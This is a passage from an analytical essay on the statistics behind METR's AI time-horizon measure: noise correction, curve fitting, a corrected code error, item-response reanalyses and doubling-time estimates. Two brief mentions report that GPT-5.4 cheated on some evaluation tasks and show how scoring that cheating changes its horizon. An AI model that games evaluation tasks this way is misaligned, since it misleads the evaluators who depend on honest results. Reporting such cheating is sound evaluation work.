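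Overestimates and underestimates of human completion time cancel at the 50% point. If half of the tasks labelled 137 minutes really take four times as long and the other half take a quarter as long, GPT-5 passes 25% of the first group and 75% of the second, which still averages 50%.

The errors no longer cancel for a model whose horizon is close to the length of the longest tasks. The tasks with the longest labels include a disproportionate number of overestimates, because overestimating a task's length makes it more likely to be among them. A model that passes a ten-hour task that METR has labelled as 25 hours gets too much credit. Errors in the labels also flatten the success curve. When the suite has plenty of tasks on both sides of the horizon, this flattening doesn't move the 50% point. The suite had few tasks beyond Opus 4.6's horizon, so a flatter curve could cross 50% at a much longer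 task length.

### Correcting for the noise

METR can't remove the errors from its data, but it can add more and see what happens. The technique is called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate", and METR applied it in these steps:

1. Take the size of the existing errors from the comparisons above. METR assumed larger errors for estimates, smaller ones for tasks with several successful attempts, and none for SWAA.
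2. Multiply each human time by a random factor, so that the data become noisier by a chosen amount, λ. A λ of 1 adds as much error variance as the data already contain.
3. Do this 200 times for each value of λ and recalculate the horizon each time.
4. Fit a curve of the form e^(kλ) to the ratio of the new horizon to the original one.
5. Set λ to −1, which stands for removing the existing errors, and read off the corrected horizon.

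For Opus 4.6, the fitted curve implies that doubling the error variance lengthens the 50% horizon by about 57%. Removing the errors should therefore divide the horizon by 1.57, reducing it from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes.

| Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard fit | After SIMEX |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon, all tasks | 11 h 59 min | 7 h 38 min |
| 50% horizon, private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | 5 h 20 min |
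| 80% horizon, all tasks | about 1 h 10 min | 1 h 16 min |
| 80% horizon, private tasks only | about 51 min | 1 h 1 min |

METR concluded that allowing for noise could cut Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25% to 40%. For models before Opus 4.5, the correction made little difference to 50% horizons but consistently raised 80% horizons. Removing the public tasks and correcting for noise are both defensible choices, and together they lower Opus 4.6's horizon to 5 hours 20 minutes, the bottom of its published interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

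The correction is very uncertain. METR has data on the effect of larger errors but not of smaller ones, so the last step assumes that the same curve continues in the other direction. Simulations that added about as much noise as the data already had also varied widely, with some leaving the horizon unchanged and others lengthening it by 150%. For the leading models as a group, METR's best guess was a cut of about 30% in the horizon, but it could not rule out anything from zero to 60%.

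In a simpler test, METR reduced every human time above eight hours to exactly eight, as if all the longer estimates were too high. This shortened recent models' 50% horizons by only 10% to 15% and had less effect on older models and on 80% horizons. Some horizons still exceeded eight hours, so METR concluded that they were not the result of wildly excessive estimates for the longest tasks. The test can't detect errors in estimates below eight hours, such as a two-hour task labelled as six.

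The corrections for noise and failed attempts work in opposite directions. Multiplying them together would put Opus 4.6's time horizon between 9 and 13 hours, though this is crude because the two may overlap.

### Errors that do not average out

Witkin criticized METR's confidence intervals for ignoring uncertainty about the human times, which he expected to be enormous. That uncertainty is large for a single task, a factor of three or four. But the errors on different tasks partly cancel, so including them widened ErnestScribbler's intervals by only 14%.

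Witkin is right, though, that resampling can't reveal a bias that all the baseliners share. ErnestScribbler tested how much such a bias might matter by shifting all the human times by as much as individual people typically differ from one another, which moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That would put Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon anywhere from 5 to 28 hours. METR would need timings from people it had recruited in some other way to learn whether its baseliners are that unrepresentative.

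METR usually argues that an error of this kind changes the time horizon in hours but not its rate of growth. Kwa and colleagues wrote that the trend would still point to AI doing week-long tasks within a decade even if the measurements were off by a factor of ten. ErnestScribbler's results support the general point, because doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

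Witkin replies that the errors are unlikely to be the same at every task length. He argues that specialists can't do a very short task much faster than anyone else, but they might finish a long one in a fraction of the recorded time. Correcting for that would shorten the longest horizons most and make growth look slower. Defenders of the chart point out that other benchmarks show a similar trend. In a comment on Transformer, which published his essay, Witkin answered that many of those benchmarks use annotators' guesses instead of timed attempts, so they can't independently confirm the trend.

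ErnestScribbler also suggested that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger baseliners, which would have the reverse effect. The recorded times for long tasks would be too short compared with those for short tasks, so recent models' horizons would also be too short and growth would be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this with the public data and asked METR for the information needed. METR's January note reports a related concern from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, who pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no timings. If the estimates used instead are consistently too high or too low, METR could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

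## How the curve is fitted

Even with exact human times, METR would have to choose a shape for the success curve. For each AI model, it has a length and a pass rate for every task, and it fits a curve to these data and reads the time horizon from it. When the suite has many tasks both shorter and longer than the horizon, most sensible curves give similar horizons. The suite had few tasks longer than Claude Opus 4.6's horizon, so the choice of curve changed the model's 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by about two.

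### What the logistic curve assumes

METR's logistic curve assumes that the odds of success fall by the same factor each time a task doubles in length. The curve is symmetric, so with a slope of 1, a model has a 91% chance of success on tasks a tenth as long as its horizon and a 9% chance on tasks ten times as long. On very short tasks, the curve predicts almost certain success. A model with a 12-hour horizon and the same slope should fail a one-minute task only about once in 720 attempts.

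This looked reasonable in March 2025, when METR announced that models almost always succeeded on the shortest tasks. But models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial, and these failures strongly affect the fit. The fitting method adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the curve assigned to each run's result. A failure therefore lowers the total by 0.69 if the curve gave the model a 50% chance of success, and by 6.9 if it gave the model a 99.9% chance.

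In its March review, METR described a model that passes only 90% of a group of tasks when the curve predicts 99.9%. The average log loss per run is then 0.69, as high as if the curve had predicted 50% for every task in the group. A flatter curve avoids most of this loss because it predicts lower success rates on easy tasks. But the curve has only two adjustable parameters, so flattening it also raises the predictions for the longest tasks.

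METR demonstrated the effect by changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes and fitting the curve again. The altered results are strictly better than the real ones, yet the 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon rose from about 1 hour 10 minutes to more than two hours.

These figures imply that the slope rose from 0.6 to nearly 1. The old and new curves cross at a task length between five and six hours, where both give a success rate of about 61%. The steeper new curve is higher on shorter tasks and lower on longer ones, so it falls to 80% at a longer task length than the old curve does, and to 50% at a shorter one.

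The same change had little effect on other models' 50% horizons. Those models fail many of the suite's longest tasks, which keeps the right-hand end of their curves low. Opus 4.6 fails few of them, so mistakes on tasks of a few minutes can add hours to its horizon.

### The error corrected in March 2026

Until March 3, 2026, a mistake in METR's code made every curve slightly too flat. The program should have looked for the horizon h and slope β that made the observed results most probable. Instead, it maximised

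10 × fit − β²

where "fit" is the weighted sum of logarithms that measures how well the curve matches the results. The β² term is a penalty on steep curves. Statisticians often add such a penalty, a technique called regularisation, to stop a fit from reaching extreme values when data are scarce. Here it pulled every slope towards zero, which METR's review describes as poorly motivated.

The penalty raised the 50% horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones. For example, if the results clearly show that a strong model passes 65% of five-hour tasks, a slope of 0.8 gives it a 50% horizon of 10 hours 50 minutes. If the penalty reduces the slope to 0.7, the curve still passes through 65% at five hours but falls more slowly, so the 50% horizon rises to 12 hours 6 minutes. A weak model's results are mostly on tasks longer than its horizon. If it passes 35% of ten-minute tasks, the same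 change in slope reduces its 50% horizon from 4 minutes 37 seconds to 4 minutes 8 seconds. The 80% horizon shrinks in both cases.

The news site Aigazine reported METR's original figure for Opus 4.6 as about 14.5 hours, with an interval from 6 to nearly 98 hours. After the correction it was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The estimate fell by about a sixth and the upper limit by about a third. METR left the penalty in its code because that was simpler than removing it, but the multiplier on the fit is now 100,000 instead of 10, so the penalty has no practical effect.

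This was a plain mistake, and METR published the correction within two weeks of adding Opus 4.6 to its chart. But a rule with a 13-hour threshold would have taken effect in February and stopped applying in March, even though neither the model nor its test results had changed.

### Other curves METR tried

In its review, METR also compared the standard curve with several alternatives it considered about equally reasonable. Most of them make the fit less sensitive to failures on easy tasks.

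One option is to put a ceiling on reliability. METR did this by multiplying the standard curve's predictions by 0.995, so that a model always has at least a one in 200 chance of failing. It based that number loosely on research into how often people fail trivial tasks. The ceiling barely changed Opus 4.6's horizon, which suggests that the model fails short tasks more often than once in 200 attempts. Repeated runs on one task tend to have the same result, so a variant of this fit gives eight failures on a single easy task less weight than failures on eight different tasks.

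The Cauchy curve has much thicker tails than the logistic curve, so it approaches certainty far more slowly. Where the logistic curve reaches 99.9%, the basic Cauchy curve reaches only 95.4%, so an occasional failure there incurs only a small penalty. METR also fitted the logistic curve by minimising the squared difference between predicted and observed success rates. This limits the penalty for a surprising failure to at most 1, whereas the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit.

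The Weibull curve comes from survival analysis and treats a failed task as a death. In the simplest survival model, every extra minute of human work carries the same risk of a fatal mistake. The Weibull curve lets that risk rise or fall as tasks get longer:

p = 0.5^((t/h)^κ)

If κ is 1, the risk per minute is constant. METR's figures for Opus 4.6 imply a κ of about 0.5, so the risk per minute falls on longer tasks. One possible explanation is that a model which gets through the first hour has probably understood the task. But a mixture of tasks that the model always passes and tasks that it always fails would produce the same curve, even if nothing changed during the work.

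The remaining fits assume almost nothing about the curve's shape. METR used a local regression, a rolling average over tasks within a factor of two in length, and two methods that require only that success never rises with task length. These methods follow the data closely but can't extrapolate. When METR added random noise to the human times, the local regression for Opus 4.6 sometimes stayed above 50% at every task length, so it gave no horizon.

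For four of the fits, the review's figures imply these horizons for Opus 4.6:

| Curve | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Standard logistic | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min |
| Logistic with reliability ceiling | about 11 h 15 min | about 1 h 17 min |
| Weibull | about 11 h 10 min | about 1 h 8 min |
| Logistic with one slope for all models | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 36 min |

METR found that reasonable alternative fitting methods lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. In an outside analysis, *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*, Gulyas (2026) found the same pattern for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, using a method that assumes only that the success rate never rises with task length. He estimated the model's 50% horizon at just under four hours, compared with METR's 4 hours 49 minutes on the original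 task suite and 5 hours 20 minutes on the revised one. He estimated its 80% horizon at about an hour and a half, roughly twice METR's 42 minutes.

These changes are smaller than the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, and the alternative estimates generally fall within METR's confidence intervals. But most of the changes lower the 50% horizons of the strongest models, so the standard curve is more likely to overstate those horizons than to understate them.

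### One slope for every model

A curve that fits the existing data well may only be matching random quirks in them. METR therefore tested each method on results left out of the fit. For each combination of AI model and task family, it removed the model's results on that family, fitted the curve to the rest and predicted the missing results. Removing whole families matters because the model's results on near-copies of a task would otherwise reveal its result on that task.

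The fit with one slope for all models did best, whether METR measured errors by squared difference or by logarithmic loss. METR had first tried pulling each model's slope partway towards the average. Predictions kept improving the more it pulled, so it gave every model the same slope. The local regression, the Weibull curve and most of the logistic versions performed about equally well.

This suggests that much of the difference between models' slopes is noise. Opus 4.6's slope of 0.6 looks unusually flat compared with the shared slope of about 0.84, based on METR's figures. Using the shared slope removes most of the distortion from failures on easy tasks, because one model's mistakes can hardly change a slope estimated from all the models. It also makes the estimate less sensitive to noise in the human times. Correcting for that noise lowers Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by only 6% with the shared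 slope, compared with 36% with the standard curve. After the correction, all four fits in the table give horizons between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes.

With a shared slope, every model's 50% horizon is about five times its 80% horizon, and models rank the same at every success rate. On METR's chart in 2025, Grok 4 led o3 at 50% but trailed it at 80%, which could not happen with a shared slope. Some models may really be more erratic than others, and a shared slope would hide that. But the test gives no evidence that METR's data can reliably measure such differences.

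Every task in the test took people 30 hours or less, so the test can't show which curve would best predict results on 40-hour tasks. This limits its use for high thresholds.

### Estimating difficulty from the results

These logistic fits assume that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In October 2026, Drew Nguyen and Fithian checked this by estimating difficulty from the AI models' own results, using item-response theory, the technique from mental testing that METR had adapted.

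Moss, who also applied item-response theory to METR's data, gives the example of 200 students who take a mathematics exam with 50 questions. A student's percentage score depends on which questions are on the exam. Item-response theory gives each student an ability, α, and each question a difficulty, θ. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the logarithm of a student's odds of answering a question correctly is α − θ.

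A student with an ability of 2 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 1 and a 27% chance of correctly answering one of difficulty 3. For a student with an ability of 3, the chances are 88% and 50%. The extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7 on every question.

A computer searches for the student abilities and question difficulties that make the whole table of right and wrong answers most probable. A question that even the strongest students usually miss gets a high difficulty.

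Many exam designers use a version with a second number for each question, the slope, which measures how sharply the question separates strong students from weak ones. METR's method is similar, but it treats AI models as the students and gives a slope to each model rather than to each task. It also sets each task's difficulty equal to the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it.

Nguyen and Fithian used the results of 26 AI models on TH1.1's 228 tasks. They compared a baseline, the logistic curve with one shared slope, with two more flexible fits. One replaces the straight-line link between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces. All 26 models share the same spline, which can bend but never lets difficulty fall as human time rises. METR had also tried splines, but with a separate one for each model, and Nguyen and Fithian think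 this is probably why METR's splines didn't beat the baseline.

Their other fit is a full item-response model. It uses the same kind of spline for the average difficulty at each task length, but also gives each task a difficulty of its own:

difficulty = average for that human time + family effect + task effect

The family effect covers what makes a group of related tasks unusually easy or hard, and the task effect does the same for a single task. The program alternates between estimating task difficulties from the results and refitting the spline to those estimates. It also treats repeated runs on one task as partly redundant. To produce a time horizon, it averages the success rate over the spread of difficulties at each task length, the calculation Moss recommended for the 80% horizon.

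To compare the fits, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. They scored the predictions in four ways. Log loss and squared error measure the accuracy of the predicted probabilities overall, and the other two scores test the 50% and 80% horizons directly. The 50% score penalizes failures on tasks shorter than the horizon and successes on longer tasks equally. The 80% score penalizes a failure on a shorter task four times as much as a success on a longer one, so a horizon scores best when placed where the success rate is 80%.

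Each score was calculated under three weightings of the task families, which made 12 comparisons. Both new fits beat the baseline on all 12, and the baseline beat METR's standard method on 11. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the generation of GPT-4. For most single models the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, and for the strongest models the three curves were nearly the same. The new fits therefore do more to correct the early part of METR's chart than to settle how long Opus 4.6's horizon was.

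### The flat stretch from two to thirty minutes

The spline is close to a straight line except between two and 30 minutes, where it is almost flat. This probably contributed to GPT-4's steep fall in METR's January revision. Tasks in that range still vary in difficulty, but human time has little of what Nguyen and Fithian call "predictiveness" there. Human time does predict difficulty well across the whole suite.

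A small gain in ability can therefore lengthen a horizon a lot. If a model passes 48% of tasks throughout the flat stretch, its 50% horizon is about two minutes. A model that passes 52% of the same tasks has a horizon of about half an hour, although the two would be hard to tell apart in use. Because of this sensitivity, some of Nguyen and Fithian's horizons for the GPT-4 generation fall outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals.

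Equal multiples of the time horizon therefore represent unequal gains in ability. Going from three minutes to 30 and going from 30 minutes to five hours are both tenfold increases, but the second takes a much larger improvement. Nguyen and Fithian call this a problem of "comparability". The two steps look the same size on METR's chart because its scale is logarithmic.

The reason for the flat stretch is uncertain. It may partly be the time people spend reading instructions, which Kwa and colleagues observed on short tasks. Long instructions make a task take longer for a person, but a model reads them almost instantly.

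Moss saw little curvature in the same relationship and considered a straight line acceptable. He was more concerned about the scatter around it. In his fit, a sizeable share of tasks were as hard for AI as typical tasks 22 times as long. The two findings are compatible, because wide scatter makes a bend hard to see, and Nguyen and Fithian's evidence for the bend includes better predictions on tasks left out of the fit.

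Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues more broadly that no measure of AI capability has units like degrees Celsius, where one degree is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale. He concludes that claims about big leaps or exponential improvement have no firm basis. The flat stretch is an example of this problem. The Rasch scale does have equal steps in one sense, since each unit multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every task, but statistics can't show whether that is what people mean by an equal improvement.

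### METR's horizons as ability scores

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the ability scores from their item-response model next to METR's published horizons, after stretching and shifting the scores to match METR's scale as closely as possible. The two sets were almost identical, with the scores accounting for 99.6% of the variation in the logarithms of METR's horizons (R² = 0.996). METR's horizons matched these scores visibly more closely than they matched the item-response model's own horizons.

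METR fits a straight-line relationship to a model's results on every task from one second to 30 hours. The flat stretch between two and 30 minutes is a small part of that range, so it hardly affects the fit. The resulting figure summarizes the model's performance on the whole suite well, but the rule that converts this performance into minutes is slightly wrong in that stretch. Nguyen and Fithian say that if the relationship does bend, the figure is better described as an ability score than as a time horizon.

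METR's figures are about as reliable as a purpose-built ability score for judging which model is more capable, or whether one is far ahead. But a model's success rate on tasks of a particular length is a better guide to how it performs on those tasks than METR's chart is.

The distinction could matter more at forty hours than it did at four minutes. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the nearly straight relationship to continue beyond the old suite's 30-hour limit. If difficulty hardly rises between 30 and 100 hours, a model could pass a forty-hour threshold after a trivial improvement and soon reach 100. If difficulty rises steeply there, several successive models could improve greatly and still stay below the threshold. The appendix of diagnostics that Kinniment and colleagues published with METR's November suite is useful because a check that assumes a straight line would not reveal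 either pattern.

### What better statistics can and cannot fix

Some of the uncertainty in a time horizon is estimation error, the difference between METR's figure and the true horizon across all the tasks the suite is meant to represent. This error arises because METR has a limited number of tasks and its curve may have the wrong shape. Until March, the regularisation penalty also distorted the fit. More tasks reduce the error, and so do better curves. Moving from separate slopes to a shared slope, and then to a shared spline, improves the curve.

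Human time would still predict difficulty for AI only loosely even if METR knew the true horizon exactly. Two four-hour tasks would still differ greatly in how often a model completes them, and running the model a thousand times on each would only measure the difference more precisely. In its March review, METR says that this loose connection and the choice of tasks are bigger sources of uncertainty than any choice of analysis. An item-response model can show how much difficulty varies among tasks that take humans the same time, and where human time stops being informative, but it can't make human time predict difficulty any better.

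It also can't fully describe a model whose strengths are uneven. The theory gives each AI model one ability, so a model that is stronger on one task should be stronger on all of them. Opus 4.6's sudden success on optimisation problems is hard to reconcile with this assumption. Nguyen and Fithian list it among the conditions for a meaningful horizon, along with representative tasks and well-measured human times. They assume all three hold and test only predictiveness and comparability.

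But their plots could help evaluators find a better measure of task size than one person's working time. Evaluators could estimate each task's difficulty from the models' results and check which measure tracks it most closely. A colleague of Cotra at METR proposed one candidate, the calendar time a large team would need. The comparison would probably settle little on the old suite because, according to Cotra, the two measures have been very similar for tasks of up to about 20 hours. It would be informative for tasks that take one person several weeks, where a team can divide the work.

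## What holds across the choices: level, ranking and growth rate

People use METR's data to say how long a model's time horizon is, which of two models is ahead, and how fast horizons are growing. An error in the estimated hours can make one of these claims wrong without affecting the others. For instance, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon could be five hours or fifteen without much effect on the doubling time.

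### Why a shared error does not change the growth rate

METR calculates growth by plotting the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against the model's release date and fitting a straight line. The doubling time depends only on the line's slope. If every horizon is k times too long, every logarithm is too high by ln k, which raises the line without changing its slope.

Suppose one model has a horizon of one hour and another, released a year later, has a horizon of four hours. The horizon doubled twice in twelve months, or once every six months. If the baseliners took twice as long as they should have, the true horizons are half an hour and two hours, which is still two doublings in twelve months.

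An error that grows with task length changes the growth rate. If a one-hour horizon is right but a later four-hour horizon should be three hours, the doubling time rises from six months to about seven and a half. Witkin suspects that METR's human times contain such an error. Doubling times barely changed in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, but the reanalysis couldn't rule one out.

Changing how the horizon is defined can have a much larger effect. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes a human-reliability standard under which horizons double every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months at a fixed 50% success threshold over the same period.

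The gap arises because the new horizon is the task length at which the model's success curve crosses the human one. If the model's curve has slope β and the human curve a flatter slope β′, doubling the model's 50% horizon multiplies the crossing point by 2 to the power β/(β − β′). The crossing point therefore moves faster when the two slopes are closer. With a human curve 72% as steep as the model's, the exponent is about 3.6, which shortens the doubling time from 6.8 months to 1.9.

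### Which model is ahead

The ranking of models can hold even when an error distorts the growth rate. If the human times for long tasks are all too high, correcting them shortens the longest horizons the most, but those horizons usually remain the longest.

METR's January revision of its tasks changed individual models' time horizons by between −57% and +55%, but the seven models with published before-and-after figures stayed in the same order. The order also held when METR ran five models on the old tasks with new testing software, although Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon went from 30% longer than o3's to twice as long.

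Overlapping confidence intervals, such as those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on TH1.1, can make rankings look less certain than they are. Both models attempted the same tasks, so a resampled suite with many easy tasks would raise both horizons together. A better check would resample the tasks repeatedly, using the same sample for both models each time, and record the ratio of their horizons.

The order of closely ranked models can still change when the models have different strengths. Grok 4 ranked above o3 at the 50% success threshold but below it at 80%, and GPT-5.4 ranks below Opus 4.6 or slightly above it depending on how METR scores cheating.

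### Doubling times from seven months to three

The published growth estimates differ by more than a factor of two. In this table, brackets show 95% confidence intervals, and the last column gives the growth per year implied by each doubling time.

| Task suite | Models released | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper | 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months | 3.3-fold |
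| TH1 | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days (162–223) | 3.6-fold |
| TH1.1, with TH1 figures for the oldest models | 2019 to 2025 | 197 days | 3.6-fold |
| TH1 | 2023 to 2025 | 165 days (129–211) | 4.6-fold |
| TH1.1 | 2023 to 2025 | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9-fold |
| TH1.1, with 2026 models added | since 2023 | 129 days (104–158) | 7.1-fold |
| TH1 | 2024 to 2025 | 109 days | 10-fold |
| TH1.1 | 2024 to 2025 | 89 days | 17-fold |
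| TH1.1 and TH2 | up to late 2026 | about 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The 129-day figure comes from Metavert and the 3.6 months from Faisal. METR gave no interval for either estimate that starts in 2024.

Comparing rows of the table separates the effect of newer models from the effect of new tasks. On TH1, leaving out models released before 2024 cuts the doubling time from 196 days to 109. The tasks are the same, so the whole drop comes from faster growth among newer models. Switching to TH1.1 with the same starting year cuts it further, to 89 days. Measured in ratios, newer models account for about three quarters of the fall from 196 to 89 and the new suite for most of the rest. The split is approximate because METR retested only some of the models.

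The new tasks shorten the estimated doubling time between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which OpenAI released 877 days apart. The two models' horizons imply a doubling every 188 days under TH1 and every 148 days under TH1.1.

Some of the apparent acceleration since 2024 may come from the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between two and 30 minutes. On the new suite, the horizon rose from about 5 minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024 to 57 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, doubling every 2.7 months, mostly across the flat stretch. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, nine months later, it doubled every 3.7 months. Two pairs of models are too few to establish a trend, but they suggest that the 89-day doubling time reflects an unusually fast period for the measure, though not necessarily for the models' underlying ability.

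This makes it hard to interpret the change from 89 days to 3.6 months (about 110 days) as a slowdown. The later estimate includes newer models, but it also combines results from two suites with different kinds of tasks.

### The shape of the trend

A doubling time describes a trend fully only if growth is exponential. METR defends its choice of an exponential curve by noting that it fitted the 2019–2025 data much better than a straight line in hours or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a fixed date. It also rejects a logistic curve, or S-curve, which looks exponential at first and later levels off. METR had seen no slowdown, and without one, tiny changes in the data can produce very different estimates of where the curve levels off.

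In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss used TH1.1 results up to GPT-5.2 to estimate task difficulty and the growth of AI ability together. He tried four curves for ability over time. The first corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon, and the second, a quadratic, to faster-than-exponential growth. The third, a power law, can produce either of these or slower-than-exponential growth, and the fourth levels off at a ceiling.

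All four curves predicted the test results about equally well, but their forecasts differ. On Moss's average estimate, the exponential curve reaches a one-month horizon in September 2028, and the quadratic curve reaches it ten months earlier. For a horizon of 125 years, a level Moss took from a forecast of automated coding, the dates are July 2032 for the exponential and December 2029 for the quadratic. The curve with a ceiling almost never reaches one month.

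Thomas Kwa replied that METR has results going back to GPT-2 in 2019, and guessed that the best fits over the whole period would be an exponential and a power law that grows slightly faster. Moss added the older models and still couldn't distinguish between the four curve shapes. He found a bend around the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in mid-2024, which no single smooth curve follows well. The long-run doubling time of seven months therefore averages a slower period and a faster one.

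Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, drew the opposite conclusion from METR about an S-curve. They fitted one to 15 record-setting models, ending with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from November 2025, and put its turning point at June 6, 2025, after which growth in hours should slow. The S-curve's typical error was about 5 minutes, compared with 18 minutes for METR's exponential.

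Much of that advantage comes from measuring errors in minutes. GPT-2's horizon was two seconds, so a curve that gets it wrong by a factor of ten is off by at most 18 seconds, while a 10% error on a model with a three-hour horizon is 18 minutes. The S-curve is therefore fitted mostly to the last few models. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10% error counts equally at any length. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and say they want to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make their own forecast.

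Newer models have gone well past this curve. An S-curve levels off at twice its height at the turning point. The best TH1 horizon in early June 2025 was o3's 94 minutes, so a turning point then would put the ceiling at a little over three hours. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the same suite, and the lower limit of Opus 4.6's interval is 5.3 hours.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a model in which AI ability is the product of two technologies, the base language model and its training to reason step by step. Each follows an S-curve, and overall growth looks exponential as long as a new technology takes over when the old one levels off. They estimated that base models passed their inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would do so in June 2026, so their forecast diverges from METR's only after July 2026.

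METR's November results are therefore the first real test of the two-part model, and they don't show the predicted plateau. But Ge and colleagues had said another breakthrough would restart growth. Unless they specify what counts as a breakthrough, continued progress can't refute the model.

The exponential did better in 2026, although its original rate did not. Starting from Opus 4.5's 5 hours 20 minutes on TH1.1, a year of growth at each rate gives these horizons:

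| Doubling time | Projected horizon after a year |
|---|---|
| 196 days | about 19 hours |
| 131 days | about 37 hours |
| 89 days | about 93 hours |

METR's November report estimated the time horizon of recent models at roughly a working week. That is close to the middle projection, though the new task suite makes the match less impressive. In January, Cotra had started from the slower trend, allowed for some acceleration, and arrived at a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. By March she considered that forecast much too conservative.

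A single year is too short to distinguish steady exponential growth from growth that is gradually speeding up, and the results don't rule out a ceiling somewhere above a week. The best evidence of a recent speed-up comes from a different measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which METR used in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the assessment found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

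If horizons kept their past relationship to the index, doubling the index's growth rate would halve the horizons' doubling time to less than two months. METR's figure of 3.6 months is well above that. Both findings could be right, since one concerns a single company and the other averages over a longer period. Outsiders can't easily check the single-company finding, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

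Lewis objects to the word "exponential" because whether growth is exponential depends on the unit. The same progress is close to linear on Nguyen and Fithian's ability scale. Hours are still the right unit for the narrower question of when models will complete tasks that take humans a given time.

### Errors in hours and in months

Because horizons grow so quickly, a large error in hours can be a modest error in time. If a horizon is wrong by a factor of k, the trend is ahead or behind by

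log₂(k) × doubling time

At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a twofold change in the horizon equals 3.6 months of growth, and a fourfold change equals 7.2 months. The table converts the effects of the main errors and choices to months in this way. A minus sign means a shorter horizon, equal to the trend's value that many months earlier.

| Error or choice | Effect on the 50% horizon, unless stated | Months on the trend |
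|---|---|---|
| Other tasks of the same kinds, Opus 4.6 | ÷2.3 to ×5.5 | −4 to +9 |
| January 2026 task revision, seven models | −57% to +55% | −4.4 to +2.3 |
| Private tasks only, Opus 4.6 | −40% | −2.7 |
| Removing noise from human times, leading models | about −30% (0 to −60%) | −1.9 (0 to −4.8) |
| Allowing for failed human attempts | +28% to +47% | +1.3 to +2 |
| Ordinary average of human times | about +25% | +1.2 |
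| Baseliners who are all unusually fast or slow | ÷2.3 to ×2.3 | −4.3 to +4.3 |
| Alternative curves, recent models | up to −35% | up to −2.2 |
| The same curves, 80% horizon | up to +100% | up to +3.6 |
| Code error corrected in March 2026 | up to −20% | up to −1.2 |
| Counting cheating as success, GPT-5.4 | ×2.3 | +4.3 |
| 80% success instead of 50% | ÷5 to ÷10 | −8 to −12 |
| Maintainers' times instead of newcomers', five small repairs | ÷5 to ÷18 | −8 to −15 |
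| OpenAI's internal research instead of METR's tasks | about ÷18 | −15 |
| Naam's version of that comparison, 80% horizon | ÷33 | −18 |

The largest factors, in the last four rows, come from changing what is measured, not from measuring the same thing more accurately. For example, a model's 80% horizon uses a higher success threshold than its 50% horizon, and timing a maintainer instead of a newcomer changes whose working time is the baseline.

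Multiplying the effects in the rows would give a meaningless total, because some changes raise the horizon, others lower it, and several partly address the same problem. For Opus 4.6, multiplying the separate effects of using only private tasks and removing noise from the human times would reduce 12 hours to about 4 hours 35 minutes, but when METR made both changes together, the result was 5 hours 20 minutes. The noise correction overlaps more with curve fitting, since it hardly changes the horizon once all models share a slope.

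Naam's factor of 33 already comes from comparing 80% horizons, so dividing by another five or ten for the higher success rate would count that adjustment twice.

Independent errors also partly cancel. If one could be a factor of 2.3 in either direction and another a factor of two, both would have to reach their limits in the same direction to produce an error of 4.6. The usual statistical rule is to square the logarithms, add them and take the square root, which gives a combined factor of about three. It works for random errors but not for a known bias, such as the regularisation mistake, which pushed all the leading models' horizons upwards.

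The interval for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, spans about 13 months of progress. That is longer than the time between the release of Opus 4.5 and METR's report of week-long horizons. At the original seven-month doubling time, it would have spanned more than two years, so faster growth makes the same error in hours matter less for predicting dates.

In Naam's comparison, the benchmark trend would have matched OpenAI's internal horizon 18 months ago. Agents inside OpenAI will take 18 months to reach today's benchmark figure only if both horizons grow at the same rate, which Naam disputes. Even at one doubling every five months, the pace of the 50% horizon in OpenAI's records, a 33-fold increase would take about 25 months.

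## Where safety policies use human task time as a threshold

METR's time horizon is not a binding safeguard trigger in Anthropic's safety policies, the 2025 frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, or the AI safety laws of California and New York.

Human task time has had weaker roles. In 2024 Anthropic used it as a checkpoint, a level at which the company would have to test a model more thoroughly. METR has used its time-horizon figure as one piece of evidence when judging whether a model is dangerous.

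### Anthropic's two-to-eight-hour checkpoint

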